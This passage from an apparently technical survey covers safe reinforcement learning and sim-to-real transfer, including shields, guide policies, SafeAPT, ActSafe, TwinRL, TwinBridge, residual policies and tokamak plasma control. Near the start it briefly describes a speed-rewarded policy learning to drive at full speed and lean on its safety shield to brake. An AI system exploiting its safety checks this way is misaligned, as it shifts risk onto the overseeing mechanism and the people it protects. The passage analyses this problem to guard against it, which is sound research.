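A margin that covered every conceivable surface would slow the vehicle much more. On the wet patch from the earlier examples, with a friction coefficient of 0.10, braking can't exceed about 1 m/s². The vehicle would need about 50 m to stop from 10 m/s, so if it could see only 10 m ahead, it could drive no faster than about 4.5 m/s. Better measurements allow a smaller margin. If tests on the actual floor show that braking never drops below 4.8 m/s², the vehicle can drive at up to 9.8 m/s.

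Learning can make a shield's error more dangerous. A careful human driver usually brakes well before the last possible moment, but a policy that is rewarded for speed and not penalized when the shield intervenes may learn to drive at full speed until the shield brakes. The vehicle then depends on the shield's stopping-distance estimate on every trip. A small penalty for each intervention would discourage this.

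### A guide policy that hands over control

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, protect a learner with a policy that knows how to move around safely but knows nothing about the task. They call it SaGui, short for "safe guide", and use it as follows:

1. In a simulator, they train the guide within a cost limit. It earns reward for covering distance, so it learns to explore widely.
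2. On the target task, a new policy, the *student*, earns the task's reward plus a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose. The bonus grows while the student's cost is too high and shrinks once the student is safe.
3. The student starts each episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.

One guide can serve many students with different tasks. However, in step 3 the guide takes over only after something unsafe has happened. That's acceptable if the cost limit permits a few bumps per episode, but a system whose first unsafe event could be hitting a person would need a critic to trigger the handover earlier.

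Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs of each. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method that did so, EGPO, used an expert policy already trained on the target task. Learning from scratch broke the limit early on, and in the hardest task it never became safe. Fine-tuning a pretrained policy didn't make learning safe either. Reducing the guide's control on a fixed schedule broke the limit in the two harder tasks.

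The student was also safe on its own at the end, unlike the policy that EGPO produced, which might still need the expert to intervene. *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the guide method, makes the weaker claim that the method "almost completely" prevents violations.

The guide's safety guarantee assumes that its actions have the same expected cost on the target task as in the simulator. The experiments changed the task but kept the physics that matter for safety, so they don't show how well a guide works across a sim-to-real gap. For example, a guide that learned to stop a car on dry ground could hit an obstacle on wet ground, even if it took over at a distance that was safe in the simulator.

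### Choosing cautiously among simulated policies

A team can also train many policies in simulation and let the real system try only those that are probably safe. Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, did this with a robot arm that hits a hockey puck toward a target. The puck has to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the table, and nobody tells the robot how slippery the surface is. The method works as follows:

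1. In simulation, build a collection of policies that send the puck to different places. Give each policy the worst safety score it gets across a range of friction values.
2. Start two statistical models from the simulated scores, one to predict each policy's real reward and the other its real safety score.
3. Discard every policy for which the predicted safety score minus κ standard deviations is below the limit. Try the remaining policy with the largest expected improvement in reward.
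4. Use the result to correct the predictions, including those for policies that send the puck to nearby places. Then repeat from step 3.

Suppose κ is 2 and the model predicts that a shot will keep the puck 18 cm from the edge, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The cautious estimate is 8 cm, so the robot doesn't try the shot. If a few safer shots nearby reduce the standard deviation to 3 cm, the estimate rises to 12 cm and the robot can try it.

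If the model's uncertainty is accurate, setting κ to 2 keeps the chance of a violation below 2.3% per attempt. But over 15 independent attempts, each at the limit of what the rule allows, the chance of at least one violation is about 29%.

The table gives the average number of violations during learning. Each simulated experiment had 20 attempts, and each real one had 15.

| Method | Simulated asteroid lander | Simulated reaching arm | Simulated puck | Real puck |
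|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Simulated safety scores never corrected | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Policies trained with one simulator setting | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| No knowledge from simulation | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

Trusting the simulated safety scores produced violations in almost 30% of the attempts on the real table, far more than using no simulation. But the method without simulation achieved an average best reward of only 0.43 out of 1 before any violation, compared with 0.97 for SafeAPT. The simulator was valuable as a starting point that real results could correct, as in Mendez and colleagues' experiments with an inaccurate twin.

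SafeAPT made 120 attempts across eight experiments on the real table without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be about 2.5% per attempt. The first attempt relies entirely on the simulator, so a large enough simulator error could make it unsafe. The method also can't produce a policy better than those already in its collection.

The SPiDR paper by As and colleagues presents the method as an alternative to both SafeAPT and Sim-to-Lab-to-Real because it needs no expensive intermediate simulator and needs real data only to choose its penalty.

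### What the learner misses

A shield can keep a learner too cautious indefinitely, because the learner gets no data on the actions the shield blocks. Suppose the widget arm's policy proposes a fast swing that is safe, but the critic misclassifies it as dangerous. The shield blocks the swing every time, so the arm never collects the data that would correct the critic. If the critic instead misclassifies a dangerous swing as safe, the arm performs it, and the resulting accident corrects the critic.

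The recorded data can also mislead the task policy. When the backup policy overrides an action, Hsu and colleagues store the action the task policy proposed, together with the result of the backup's action. The task policy then learns how the robot behaves with the backup in place, which is useful as long as the backup stays. But driving at a wall can look harmless in this data, so removing the backup later may be dangerous.

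In Yang and colleagues' experiments, having the guide collect all the data was safe, but the student didn't learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. When the student collected all the data itself, it learned such a policy but broke the cost limit early in training. Letting the student start each episode gave it experience of its own actions and kept the total cost within the limit.

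As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, warn that filtering a policy's actions can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". Their method chooses whole policies that are safe to run and informative:

1. Start with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator.
2. Learn a model of the real system from the data so far, including how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Find the policies that meet the cost limit even under the worst predictions consistent with the data.
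4. Run the one with the most uncertain outcomes, and update the model.
5. Once enough policies count as safe, switch from exploring to maximizing reward.

Each run reduces the model's uncertainty, so less cautious policies can qualify as safe. The best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and a learner that only maximizes reward might never collect the data needed to reach it.

With high probability, this procedure is safe in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the system responds smoothly to actions. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the horizon, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by at least 64.

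ActSafe learned two simple simulated balancing tasks much faster than the bound implies. It explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost, while a version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs. However, ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

Tasks with camera images need neural networks, and a network with random starting weights can't predict what is safe. The ActSafe experiments by As and colleagues therefore began with 200,000 warm-up steps in which safety didn't count. At the pace of Telrandhe and Sharma's home-built arm, that would be more than three hours of unprotected movement. After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded its cost limit much less than earlier methods. A simulator is the obvious place for such a warm-up, though the model then starts with the simulator's errors. Wendl and colleagues' race car, which kept a cautious simulator-trained policy in reserve,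 shows that starting in a simulator can work on hardware.

### Limits that need no model

A speed limit in a robot arm's motor controller works even if the policy, the critic and the simulator are all wrong. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving the arm's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. A force limit caps how hard the arm can push. Neither limit keeps the arm from spilling a chemical or slowly crushing something fragile. A slow arm also makes fewer attempts per hour, and a policy that has learned at low speed may fail at full speed.

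Robots that work near people often slow down as someone approaches, or limit their speed and force so that contact does little harm. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) implements both approaches by braking along the policy's planned path. In simulated handling tasks with a moving obstacle, this was significantly more successful than a filter that changed the robot's movements in reaction to danger, and about as successful as the same controller with its protection turned off. This is probably because braking keeps the robot in positions covered by the policy's training, while a sideways push may move it out of them. But stopping before contact requires knowing how quickly the arm can brake, so this protection still partly depends on a model.

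A human with a stop button can recognize dangers that nobody programmed the system to detect, but needs time to react. If that takes half a second, the vehicle from the braking example travels 5 m before its brakes engage and needs 17.5 m in total to stop. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels only 12.5 cm in the same time, so a stop button is most useful together with a low speed limit. Stopping must also be safe. A drone that loses power falls, and some chemical processes become dangerous without constant control.

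*Compliant* hardware gives way on contact. Suppose a table is 6 mm higher than the simulator assumes, and the robot tries to move its gripper to where the surface should be. If the gripper and arm together have a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimeter, they press on the table with 120 newtons. A spring of 1 newton per millimeter between them reduces the force to under 6 newtons.

Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested this idea on a real robot that had to pick up objects. The policy trained with a rigid gripper in a randomized simulator and used a compliant gripper only at deployment. With the table 6 mm too high, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts with the rigid gripper and 63.3% with the compliant one. Safety stops fell from 53.3% of attempts to 16.7%. The percentages are consistent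 with 30 attempts per gripper. If so, the drop in safety stops is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for more lifts is weaker.

Although the compliant gripper made the robot less like its simulator, it improved the results because small position errors did less harm. Compliance also generally helped in the other tests, which included objects the policy had not seen in training. But the gripper can't absorb an error larger than the distance it can bend, and it doesn't reduce the momentum of the arm behind it.

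## Finishing the learning with little real data

A policy trained in a simulator can be fine-tuned on a real robot for hours without improving, and it can even lose abilities it started with, although in principle fine-tuning should remove any mistakes it learned in the simulator. Methods that avoid these failures usually transfer more than the policy, such as demonstrations or a reward model from the simulator.

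### Why practice can stall

A transferred policy can be so bad that fine-tuning has almost nothing to build on. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a low-cost platform for testing AI in connected devices. On this platform, a policy trained in a simulator got a normalized score below 0.03 on both systems that included real-world factors.

A policy that starts well can also lose ability as it trains on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training sessions on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car, and traces this loss to the value function's estimates of future reward. Suppose a simulated car can brake late and still stop on its target, so late braking gets a high estimate. On the real track the tires slip and the estimate is too high, but the next update still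 makes late braking more likely. The car then skids into positions it rarely met in simulation, where the estimates are even less accurate, and the policy gets steadily worse.

Their remedy is to correct the value function before its errors can make the policy worse. They keep earlier data in the training mix, update the value function several times per policy update, and make the policy updates small. If each update of the value function leaves a fraction q of its error, M updates leave q^M. With q = 0.9, 20 updates leave 12% of the error. The full method made learning stable on all three robots, though a person had to reset the robot after every episode.

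Stable updates don't help if the real episodes contain nothing useful to learn from. Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate this with a task that works like a combination lock. At each step, the robot can continue or quit. Quitting gives at most half a point and can't be undone. Continuing to the end gives a full point if the last move works, which has a probability of 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 on the real system. Continuing is therefore worth an average of 0.25 points in the simulator, where the best policy quits immediately, and 0.75 points on the real system, where the best policy continues to the end.

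The simulator is wrong only about the last move, but a policy that quits immediately never gets that far. Standard fine-tuning adds some random actions, but these rarely help. A robot that acts completely at random will continue 20 times in a row about once in a million episodes. If it follows the simulator's policy and picks a random action only 20% of the time, it continues with probability 0.1 at each step, and does so 20 times in a row once in 10^20 episodes.

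Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a team that runs the simulator's best policy with random actions mixed in needs at least on the order of 2^H real episodes to reliably get the loss below ε/32, where H is the horizon and ε is the simulator's error per step. By the simulation lemma, direct transfer starts with a loss of at most 2H²ε, but training with random actions mixed in may never remove the part proportional to ε. Learning from scratch with random exploration also takes exponentially many episodes in the worst case. More carefully directed exploration can avoid the problem in theory, but these methods are often too complex to use in practice.

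### Transferring policies that explore

In the lock example, the simulator and the real system behave identically until the last move. If a team trains a policy in the simulator to reach that move, instead of to earn the most reward, the policy will also reach it on the real system, at the first attempt. Wagenmaker and colleagues build their method on this idea:

1. In the simulator, train a set of policies that together reach as wide a range of situations as possible.
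2. For half of the real episodes, run one of these policies up to some step and then choose actions at random.
3. Use the results to estimate the value of each action, and derive a new policy from the estimates.
4. Run the new policy and the simulator's best policy for a quarter of the real episodes each, and keep the better one.

The random actions in step 2 are essential because a simulator may treat two actions as equivalent when one is better on the real system. Policies that cover everything in the simulator may then never try the better action.

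With this method, the number of real episodes needed grows as a power of the horizon instead of exponentially. The proof requires that

ε ≤ λ/(64dHA³)

where d is the number of features that describe the simulator's behavior, A is the number of actions, and λ measures how easily policies in the simulator can reach every combination of features. With λ = 0.1, d = H = 10 and A = 4, the limit on ε is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The simulator may misplace only one part in four million of the probability at each step.

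The method adds little when the simulator is that accurate, because by the simulation lemma direct transfer would already lose at most 0.00005 out of a possible 10. The theorem's number of episodes is also enormous. It is proportional to d²H¹⁶ divided by the eighth power of the permitted loss, which comes to 10^18 before constants with the same d and H and a permitted loss of 1. The theorem is valuable because it shows that a simulator can remove an exponential barrier even when direct transfer can't, but it doesn't give a usable guarantee for a robot.

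The robot experiment is more encouraging. A real arm had to push a 7.5 cm wide puck from the center of a surface to its edge. Policies trained in simulation couldn't do this on the real arm, even when training randomized the friction. Wagenmaker and colleagues then trained 15 exploration policies in simulation, rewarding them for the task and for behaving differently from one another. These policies collected data on the real arm while a standard algorithm used that data to train a task policy.

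After about 90 minutes of this, the arm could do the task in all six runs. Fine-tuning the simulator's task policy in the usual way succeeded in none of six, and learning from scratch did worse still. If the first two methods were equally good, a split this extreme would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the difference is probably not luck, even with so few runs.

In a simulated test, a robot had to touch a hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick. Exploration policies trained for both variety and the task were much more useful than policies trained only for variety. These policies deliberately seek out unfamiliar situations. This is harmless with a puck, but on a dangerous system they would need a shield or backup controller even more than an ordinary policy does.

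### TwinRL: demonstrations from places nobody demonstrated

In *TwinRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same kind of stall with a real arm that had to insert a block into a slot. They fine-tuned Octo, a pretrained robot policy, on 30 human demonstrations that all ended in one region of the workspace. In the rest of the workspace, the policy's success rate was 0%. The arm then practiced there on its own for about two hours and still couldn't succeed reliably. It earned a reward only for success, so most attempts gave it no sign of what to change.

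Adding 30 demonstrations generated in a digital twin raised success in the new region to 62.5% before any reinforcement learning. Having a person correct the arm during practice helped less. The policy exceeded 90% success in the familiar region after about 45 minutes, but in the new region it learned slowly and erratically and didn't reach a comparable level.

In the first of the method's three stages, Xu and colleagues build the twin from a one-minute phone video and use it to generate demonstrations. The software takes one successful movement and adapts it to many starting positions and targets. It moves each object along a specified path and checks for collisions, but it doesn't compute how a block sticks or slips. These limited physics are enough to show the policy roughly where to move.

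The amount of twin data for each region matters. For a hexagonal block, with the same 30 real demonstrations each time, the success rates before reinforcement learning were:

| Twin demonstrations, familiar region | Twin demonstrations, new region | Success, familiar region | Success, new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 30% |
| 60 | 30 | 80% | 40% |
| 30 | 60 | 70% | 70% |

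In the second stage, the policy practices in many copies of the twin, and its recorded attempts join the data for real-world training. Demonstrations show only competent behavior, which makes it hard for a value function to evaluate the clumsy attempts that follow. With 20 successful twin attempts in the data, real-world training on the hexagonal block reached 100% success in 3,500 steps, compared with 90% in 5,000 steps without them.

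Xu and colleagues expected failed attempts from the twin to help too, but when they added 40 of them to the 20 successes, training took 7,000 steps and reached only 70%. They suggest that the twin's failures were random and didn't resemble the real arm's failures. This is plausible for a twin without contact physics, since the hard part of this task is friction between the block and the board.

The third stage is practice on the real arm, with a person ready to take over. The computer first runs the policy in the twin from many starting positions, and the real arm then practices mostly from those with low success rates. For this purpose, the twin only has to identify the difficult positions. In a comparison with five attempts per position, it got the success rates wrong but mostly ranked the positions correctly. With this guidance, the policy reached 100% success on the hexagonal block in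 about 14 minutes, and practice without it was slower.

Real practice took about 20 minutes on average across four tasks (placing a banana on a plate, inserting two kinds of block and erasing a whiteboard). This was at least 30% less than for HiL-SERL and ConRFT, two baselines that combine reinforcement learning with human corrections. In regions without real demonstrations, the baselines learned more slowly or didn't reach comparable success in the same time.

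Timing stopped when the arm had succeeded ten times in a row without help, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% by the earlier calculation. The final test is better evidence, with an average success rate of 95% over five rounds of ten attempts in each region for each task.

### TwinBridge: transferring a measure of progress

The two-hour stall happened because a *sparse reward*, which is given only for success, scores a near miss the same as any other failure. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by transferring a reward model along with the policy. Its robots perform five laboratory tasks, such as loading a tube into a centrifuge and transferring liquid with a pipette.

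A simulator can measure progress directly because it has the exact position of every object and a record of every contact. In tube loading, it can detect when the gripper has secured the tube and when the tube has cleared the rack, and it can measure how deep the tube sits in the holder. On the real robot, this information has to come from camera images. Sun and colleagues therefore train a network to recognize these milestones and estimate progress between them, using simulated images that the simulator labels automatically and a small number of real images labeled by people.

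The software pays for each milestone only once, and only in the right order. It also pays for progress beyond the previous best, so pulling a tube out and pushing it back in earns nothing. If C_t is the total credit at step t, the extra reward for the step is

β(C_{t+1} − C_t)/γ^t

where β sets the size of the extra rewards and γ is the discount factor. When the episode ends, the software takes back all the credit. The discounted extra rewards then add up to zero, so a robot can't profit from collecting milestones without finishing the task. It just gets feedback earlier. In theory, this also limits the harm from a false milestone, which may slow down learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

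The success rates below were measured after at most 25 minutes of real practice per task. A *dense reward* also gives credit for partial progress.

| Task | Simulated policy and dense rewards | Dense rewards only | Neither | Imitating human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a tube | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Removing a lid | 100% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Loading a tube | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
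| Attaching a pipette tip | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Pipetting | 100% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Average | 98% | 92% | 44% | 76% |

The reward model seems to have mattered more for final success. Adding it raised the average from 44% to 92%, and adding the simulated policy then raised it to 98%. Each figure comes from the last ten episodes of training, so the second difference is 49 successes against 46 out of 50, which could easily be chance. The simulated policy did save time. With it, lifting a tube reached 80% success after about 3.9 minutes instead of 9.2, and removing a lid took 7.6 minutes instead of 12.9.

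However, the experiment did not test a simulated policy with sparse rewards. A good starting policy succeeds fairly often, so it may learn well from sparse rewards too. If that combination had reached 90% success, either transfer alone would have been nearly enough. The closest evidence comes from training inside the twin, where both groups started from pretrained policies. On four tasks, dense rewards raised success to 90–100%, while sparse rewards never got above 50%. On the fifth, attaching a pipette tip, both reached 100%. These results make it more likely that the reward model was the important part, but they don't settle the question for real robots.

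The last column of the table shows that reinforcement learning isn't always the best use of a person's time. HG-DAgger, which simply imitates human corrections, averaged 76% and did much better than reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. (HiL-SERL, also with sparse rewards, averaged 4%.)

Sun and colleagues also tested the reward model on 50 real recordings. It scored 99.3% at recognizing milestones, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections. But all 50 recordings were of successful attempts, so this test can't show how often the model rewards a failed grasp.

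### Values from the simulator

A value function learned in simulation also measures progress, and many training algorithms produce one anyway. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, keep it fixed and use it to guide real practice. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the ordinary reward and V is the simulated value function. The robot is therefore rewarded immediately for reaching a state with a higher simulated value. The method also looks only k steps ahead, with k set to 1 or 4 on the real robot. When a robot learns to hammer in a nail, the simulator supplies the knowledge that a raised hammer above the nail is a good position, and real practice supplies the commands that get it there.

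This can work even if the simulator's physics is quite wrong. Suppose a real pendulum has friction that the simulator leaves out. The simulated motor commands will then fail, but a stronger command can cancel the friction and produce the same swing. The simulated values still favor the right positions. The formal condition is that in every state, some real action satisfies

r + γ × (expected value of V(s′)) ≥ V(s)

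so that the robot can always make the progress that V predicts. If the real motor is too weak to overcome the friction, the condition fails, and V may lead the robot toward a position it can't reach.

When the condition holds, an error of up to e in the simulated values lowers the policy's return by roughly γ^k × e. An earlier bound without the condition gives γ^k/(1 − γ^k) × e. With γ = 0.99 and k = 4, the two bounds are about 0.96e and 24e, ignoring constants. The smaller bound is why looking only a few steps ahead can be enough.

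In the real experiments, the method reached 100% success within an hour at hammering and at pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball, and 70% within two hours at inserting a table leg. Direct transfer did poorly on all five tasks, even with domain randomization or a simulator fitted to real data. Ordinary fine-tuning was slower and sometimes lost abilities during training. The method needs a separate system to track the objects' positions, because Yin and colleagues hadn't found a good way to compute the rewards from camera images.

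*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to raw sensor data such as camera images. The robot chooses actions by predicting the results of many possible movements and scoring them. The scoring networks are trained in simulation and then stay fixed, and the real data correct only the predictions. This correction compares what the model predicted with what happened, so it needs no rewards from the real system. The simulated training data deliberately include mistakes and recoveries so that the model can recognize bad movements as well as good ones. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method improved performance on two assembly tasks and two walking tasks, while other fine-tuning methods struggled to improve or got worse.

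*SLowRL* (2026) found the opposite for walking robots. Keeping the simulator-trained value function fixed gave misleading estimates and made learning unstable. Similar errors appeared in work by As, Tirumala and colleagues, possibly because their value function scores actions and so includes the simulator's assumptions about what each action does. Yin and colleagues and Levy and colleagues instead use simulated values to judge where the robot ends up, and learn from real data how to get there. Even then, a fixed value function favors behavior that worked in the simulator. If the real system allows a better method that the simulator undervalues, a learner that looks only a few steps ahead may never find it.

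### Adding a correction to the old policy

A team can also leave the simulator-trained policy unchanged and train a second one to correct it. The robot then carries out

action = simulated policy's action + correction

The second network is a *residual policy*. Huang and colleagues' editors work the same way but learn corrections that are useful across many tasks. This approach is attractive because the robot starts with the behavior it already has and can't forget the original policy, since training never changes that policy.

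Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *SPARR*, used this method to insert small plugs into sockets. The original policy learned in simulation from the positions of the robot and the parts. The residual policy learns on the real robot from camera images and force readings. This division means that nobody has to simulate realistic images, and the corrections can depend on details the simulator lacks, such as manufacturing defects. Training took three steps:

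1. Run the original policy with random variations until it has succeeded 20 times, and save these attempts.
2. Train the residual policy for half an hour on a mix of the saved successes and new attempts.
3. Whenever a new success is faster than half of the saved ones, save it too.

Across ten tasks, success rates reached 95–100%. On the four tasks for which Guo and colleagues list exact figures, the original policy alone succeeded 65–80% of the time. A new policy given the same 20 successes and half hour performed poorly, so much of the method's success depended on the original policy. The method also helped with unfamiliar parts. A policy trained on a round peg couldn't turn a rectangular one to fit its hole, but the residual policy learned the rotation, and the robot succeeded in all 20 test attempts.

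These tasks were favorable because Guo and colleagues chose ten out of 100 on which the original policy had succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation. They also state that a residual policy can't make up for an original policy that almost never succeeds on the real robot. It would have helped little in the unfamiliar region of the TwinRL experiment, where the starting policy scored 0%.

The necessary correction is sometimes small. *SLowRL* changes the weights of the original policy instead of adding a second one, and the simplest possible change to each table of weights (a *rank-one* update) was enough to adapt its walking robots. Small corrections also keep the robot close to familiar behavior, which should make exploration safer but doesn't guarantee safety. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) lists dangerous random exploration and the need for a lot of real data among the remaining problems of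 residual methods.

### What the minutes leave out

The short training times in these papers cover only one part of the work on the real system.

| Method | Real practice | Other real-world work |
|---|---|---|
| TwinRL, by Xu and colleagues | About 20 minutes | 30 demonstrations per task, human takeovers, a scan of the scene |
| TwinBridge, by Sun and colleagues | At most 25 minutes | Human takeovers, labeled real recordings, a twin of each scene |
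| SPARR, by Guo and colleagues | 30 minutes | 20 successful attempts beforehand, measurement of the goal position |

Some of this extra work is minor. Scanning and reconstructing a scene for TwinRL took about 15 minutes per task, not including software development. Guo and colleagues' method needs no human corrections during training, but someone first has to guide the arm through the insertion by hand because the reward depends on knowing exactly where the plug should end up.

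TwinRL also reduced human takeovers, which is arguably more useful than the minutes it saved, because a robot that practices for 20 minutes with an expert at the controls isn't learning on its own. In Xu and colleagues' test with the hexagonal block, a person controlled the HiL-SERL baseline for about 80% of the steps early in training, while TwinRL needed less help from the start and soon needed almost none. Sun and colleagues also report that human help declined during training, with none in the final episodes of their full method.

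Reported amounts of real data can be misleading because they may leave out failed attempts. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) used about half an hour of real motion to fine-tune a robot to move a chess king, but that figure covers only the 259 successful moves in the dataset. Pretraining in simulation still had a large benefit. After fine-tuning on 128 of the real moves, a policy pretrained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, compared with two of 25 for a policy without that pretraining. With only 32 real moves, the pretrained policy succeeded in seven trials, and the other policy never gripped the king.

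The final training time also leaves out tuning, which Yin and colleagues found time-consuming for every method they tested on the real robot. Each setting that a team tries and rejects uses up real practice. A fair comparison with learning from scratch would have to include all the robot and human time, even from failed runs.

The tests are also small. An episode in the TwinBridge experiments can last up to 51 seconds, so 25 minutes fits only about 30 full-length episodes, and the reported success rate comes from the last ten. Guo and colleagues write that factories typically need success rates of 95% or more, but their 20 test attempts per task are too few to establish a rate that high.

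In nearly all of these experiments, a robot arm handles small objects on a table, and a person can quickly put everything back after a failure. The three methods in the table were evaluated on success and speed, but none sets a limit on harm during practice. Such a limit would matter if the centrifuge tubes contained something infectious.

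## Five applications, from fusion plasma to software agents

Mistakes do more harm in fusion machines, cars, hydropower plants and diabetes treatment than with a robot arm at a table, so a policy has to learn much more before its first real trial. Software agents that act on websites and computer networks pose a different problem, because their practice environment can turn out to be connected to real systems.

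### Fusion plasma

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Its controller adjusts the voltages of the magnet coils thousands of times a second. Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but any small movement up or down grows exponentially unless the controller corrects it. In one experiment on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, the growth rate was 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected displacement would have quadrupled every millisecond.

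An untrained policy would lose the plasma almost at once, and a plasma that escapes vertically can put severe electromagnetic loads on the machine. Conventional controllers sometimes lose the plasma too. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 recent plasma discharges on their machine ended in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical movement caused 77% of these.

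The first major success came from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on the TCV tokamak with no further learning. Their simulator computed the currents in the coils and vessel and the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, but not how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, a few parameters represented the plasma's pressure, its resistance and how strongly the current concentrates in the middle. The researchers varied these at random during training, within ranges taken from past experiments.

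The team also ended any simulated episode that entered conditions where it knew the simulator was inaccurate, with a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid those conditions. It used a similar method for a hardware fault in which TCV's power supplies can get stuck when the current in a coil changes direction. The reward discouraged currents near zero, so the policy learned to apply a higher voltage and pass through zero quickly. This is a good way to handle a simulator's known faults, but it doesn't protect against unknown ones.

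On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma, and the policy took over all 19 coils at a preset moment. Automated tests had already confirmed that the policy could compute each command within the 50 microseconds available. Typical errors in the main test were 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape; the team had aimed to stay within 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. In harder tests, the policies produced several unusual plasma shapes, with typical shape errors of up to 1.6 cm, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

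Some quantities settled slightly away from their targets. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), substantially reduced this error for the plasma current. It also improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time for new tasks to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

The missing heat physics caused more trouble on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tested their policies at the end of other teams' discharges, so a failure wouldn't spoil those teams' experiments. They had trained the first policies on simulated plasmas that had no external heating and cooled during each episode. The real plasma was heated, so its pressure was higher. One policy generated 15%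 less total coil current than in the reference case, and the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

For the next set of policies, Subbotin and colleagues multiplied measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor and held them constant throughout each simulated episode. The simulator still had no full model of heating, but the policies were now trained on plasmas that stayed hot and so resembled the real ones in the relevant respects. The policies' errors no longer grew with the pressure, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's position.

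The best of these policies usually kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm across 11 discharges. That figure covers only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, so it excludes any disturbance just after the policy took over. The policies were much less accurate at controlling the height of the *X-point*, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. The X-point was typically off by 4 cm vertically and 0.4 cm horizontally. Its height depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training procedure didn't control.

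Xing and colleagues built their simulator for EXL-50U, a tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN, from recordings of individual discharges. Every 10 milliseconds of simulated time, it switches to a new set of equations calculated from the recording, so the simulated plasma changes as the real one did. To match the measurements, they had to multiply the simulated vertical position by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another. Without this factor and some added sensor noise, the simulated plasma in the second discharge tended to escape, although the real one had stayed under control. A correction that large, with a different value for each discharge, may well be compensating for physics missing from the simulator.

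Researchers trained a policy on one plasma discharge and tested it on a simulation of another. It used about a third less voltage than the machine's existing controller, but its accumulated position error score was twice as bad. Much of the error came from a small, persistent offset. When they added a term that builds up while the plasma stays off target, the error score fell to less than half of the existing controller's, and the policy still used less voltage.

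The policy then took over the real plasma in more than ten discharges, for a preset window each time, and kept it stable throughout. In seven of them that Xing and colleagues describe as representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm. This is about as accurate as the existing controller, with less work for the coil. It's a solid result, though a modest improvement, and short windows say little about how often the policy would lose the plasma in routine use. (On a machine where over a third of discharges disrupt anyway, one more costs relatively little. A power plant couldn't accept that rate.)

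Future reactors pose a harder version of the problem because they have no past discharges to learn from. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained and tested a policy entirely in simulation, for a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, an international reactor under construction. The policy simultaneously controls the plasma's stored energy and its *safety factor*, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist and helps to indicate stability. It got both within 5% of their targets in 85 of 100 cases. In most of the failures, the plasma current and the heating were already at their upper limits, so no policy could have raised them further.

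To test how much the policy relied on its simulator, Choi and colleagues ran it in two others that calculate heat loss differently and assume different densities and heating efficiency. The typical error was 3.2% in the original simulator and 5.3% and 4.3% in the others, on somewhat different sets of targets. This is the kind of test a team should run before a real trial, and the result is encouraging. But the three simulators have a lot in common, including the equations for the magnetic field, and this test would miss any error in the parts they share. The policy also came from a single training run.

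Another of their tests shows a limit of feedback. With a target of 270 megajoules, they made the energy sensor read 50 megajoules too high. The policy reduced the heating until the reading was back near 270, which left the true energy at about 223, or 17% below the target. Choi and colleagues conclude that the policy responded correctly to its measurements. It cannot distinguish a bad sensor from a plasma with too much energy.

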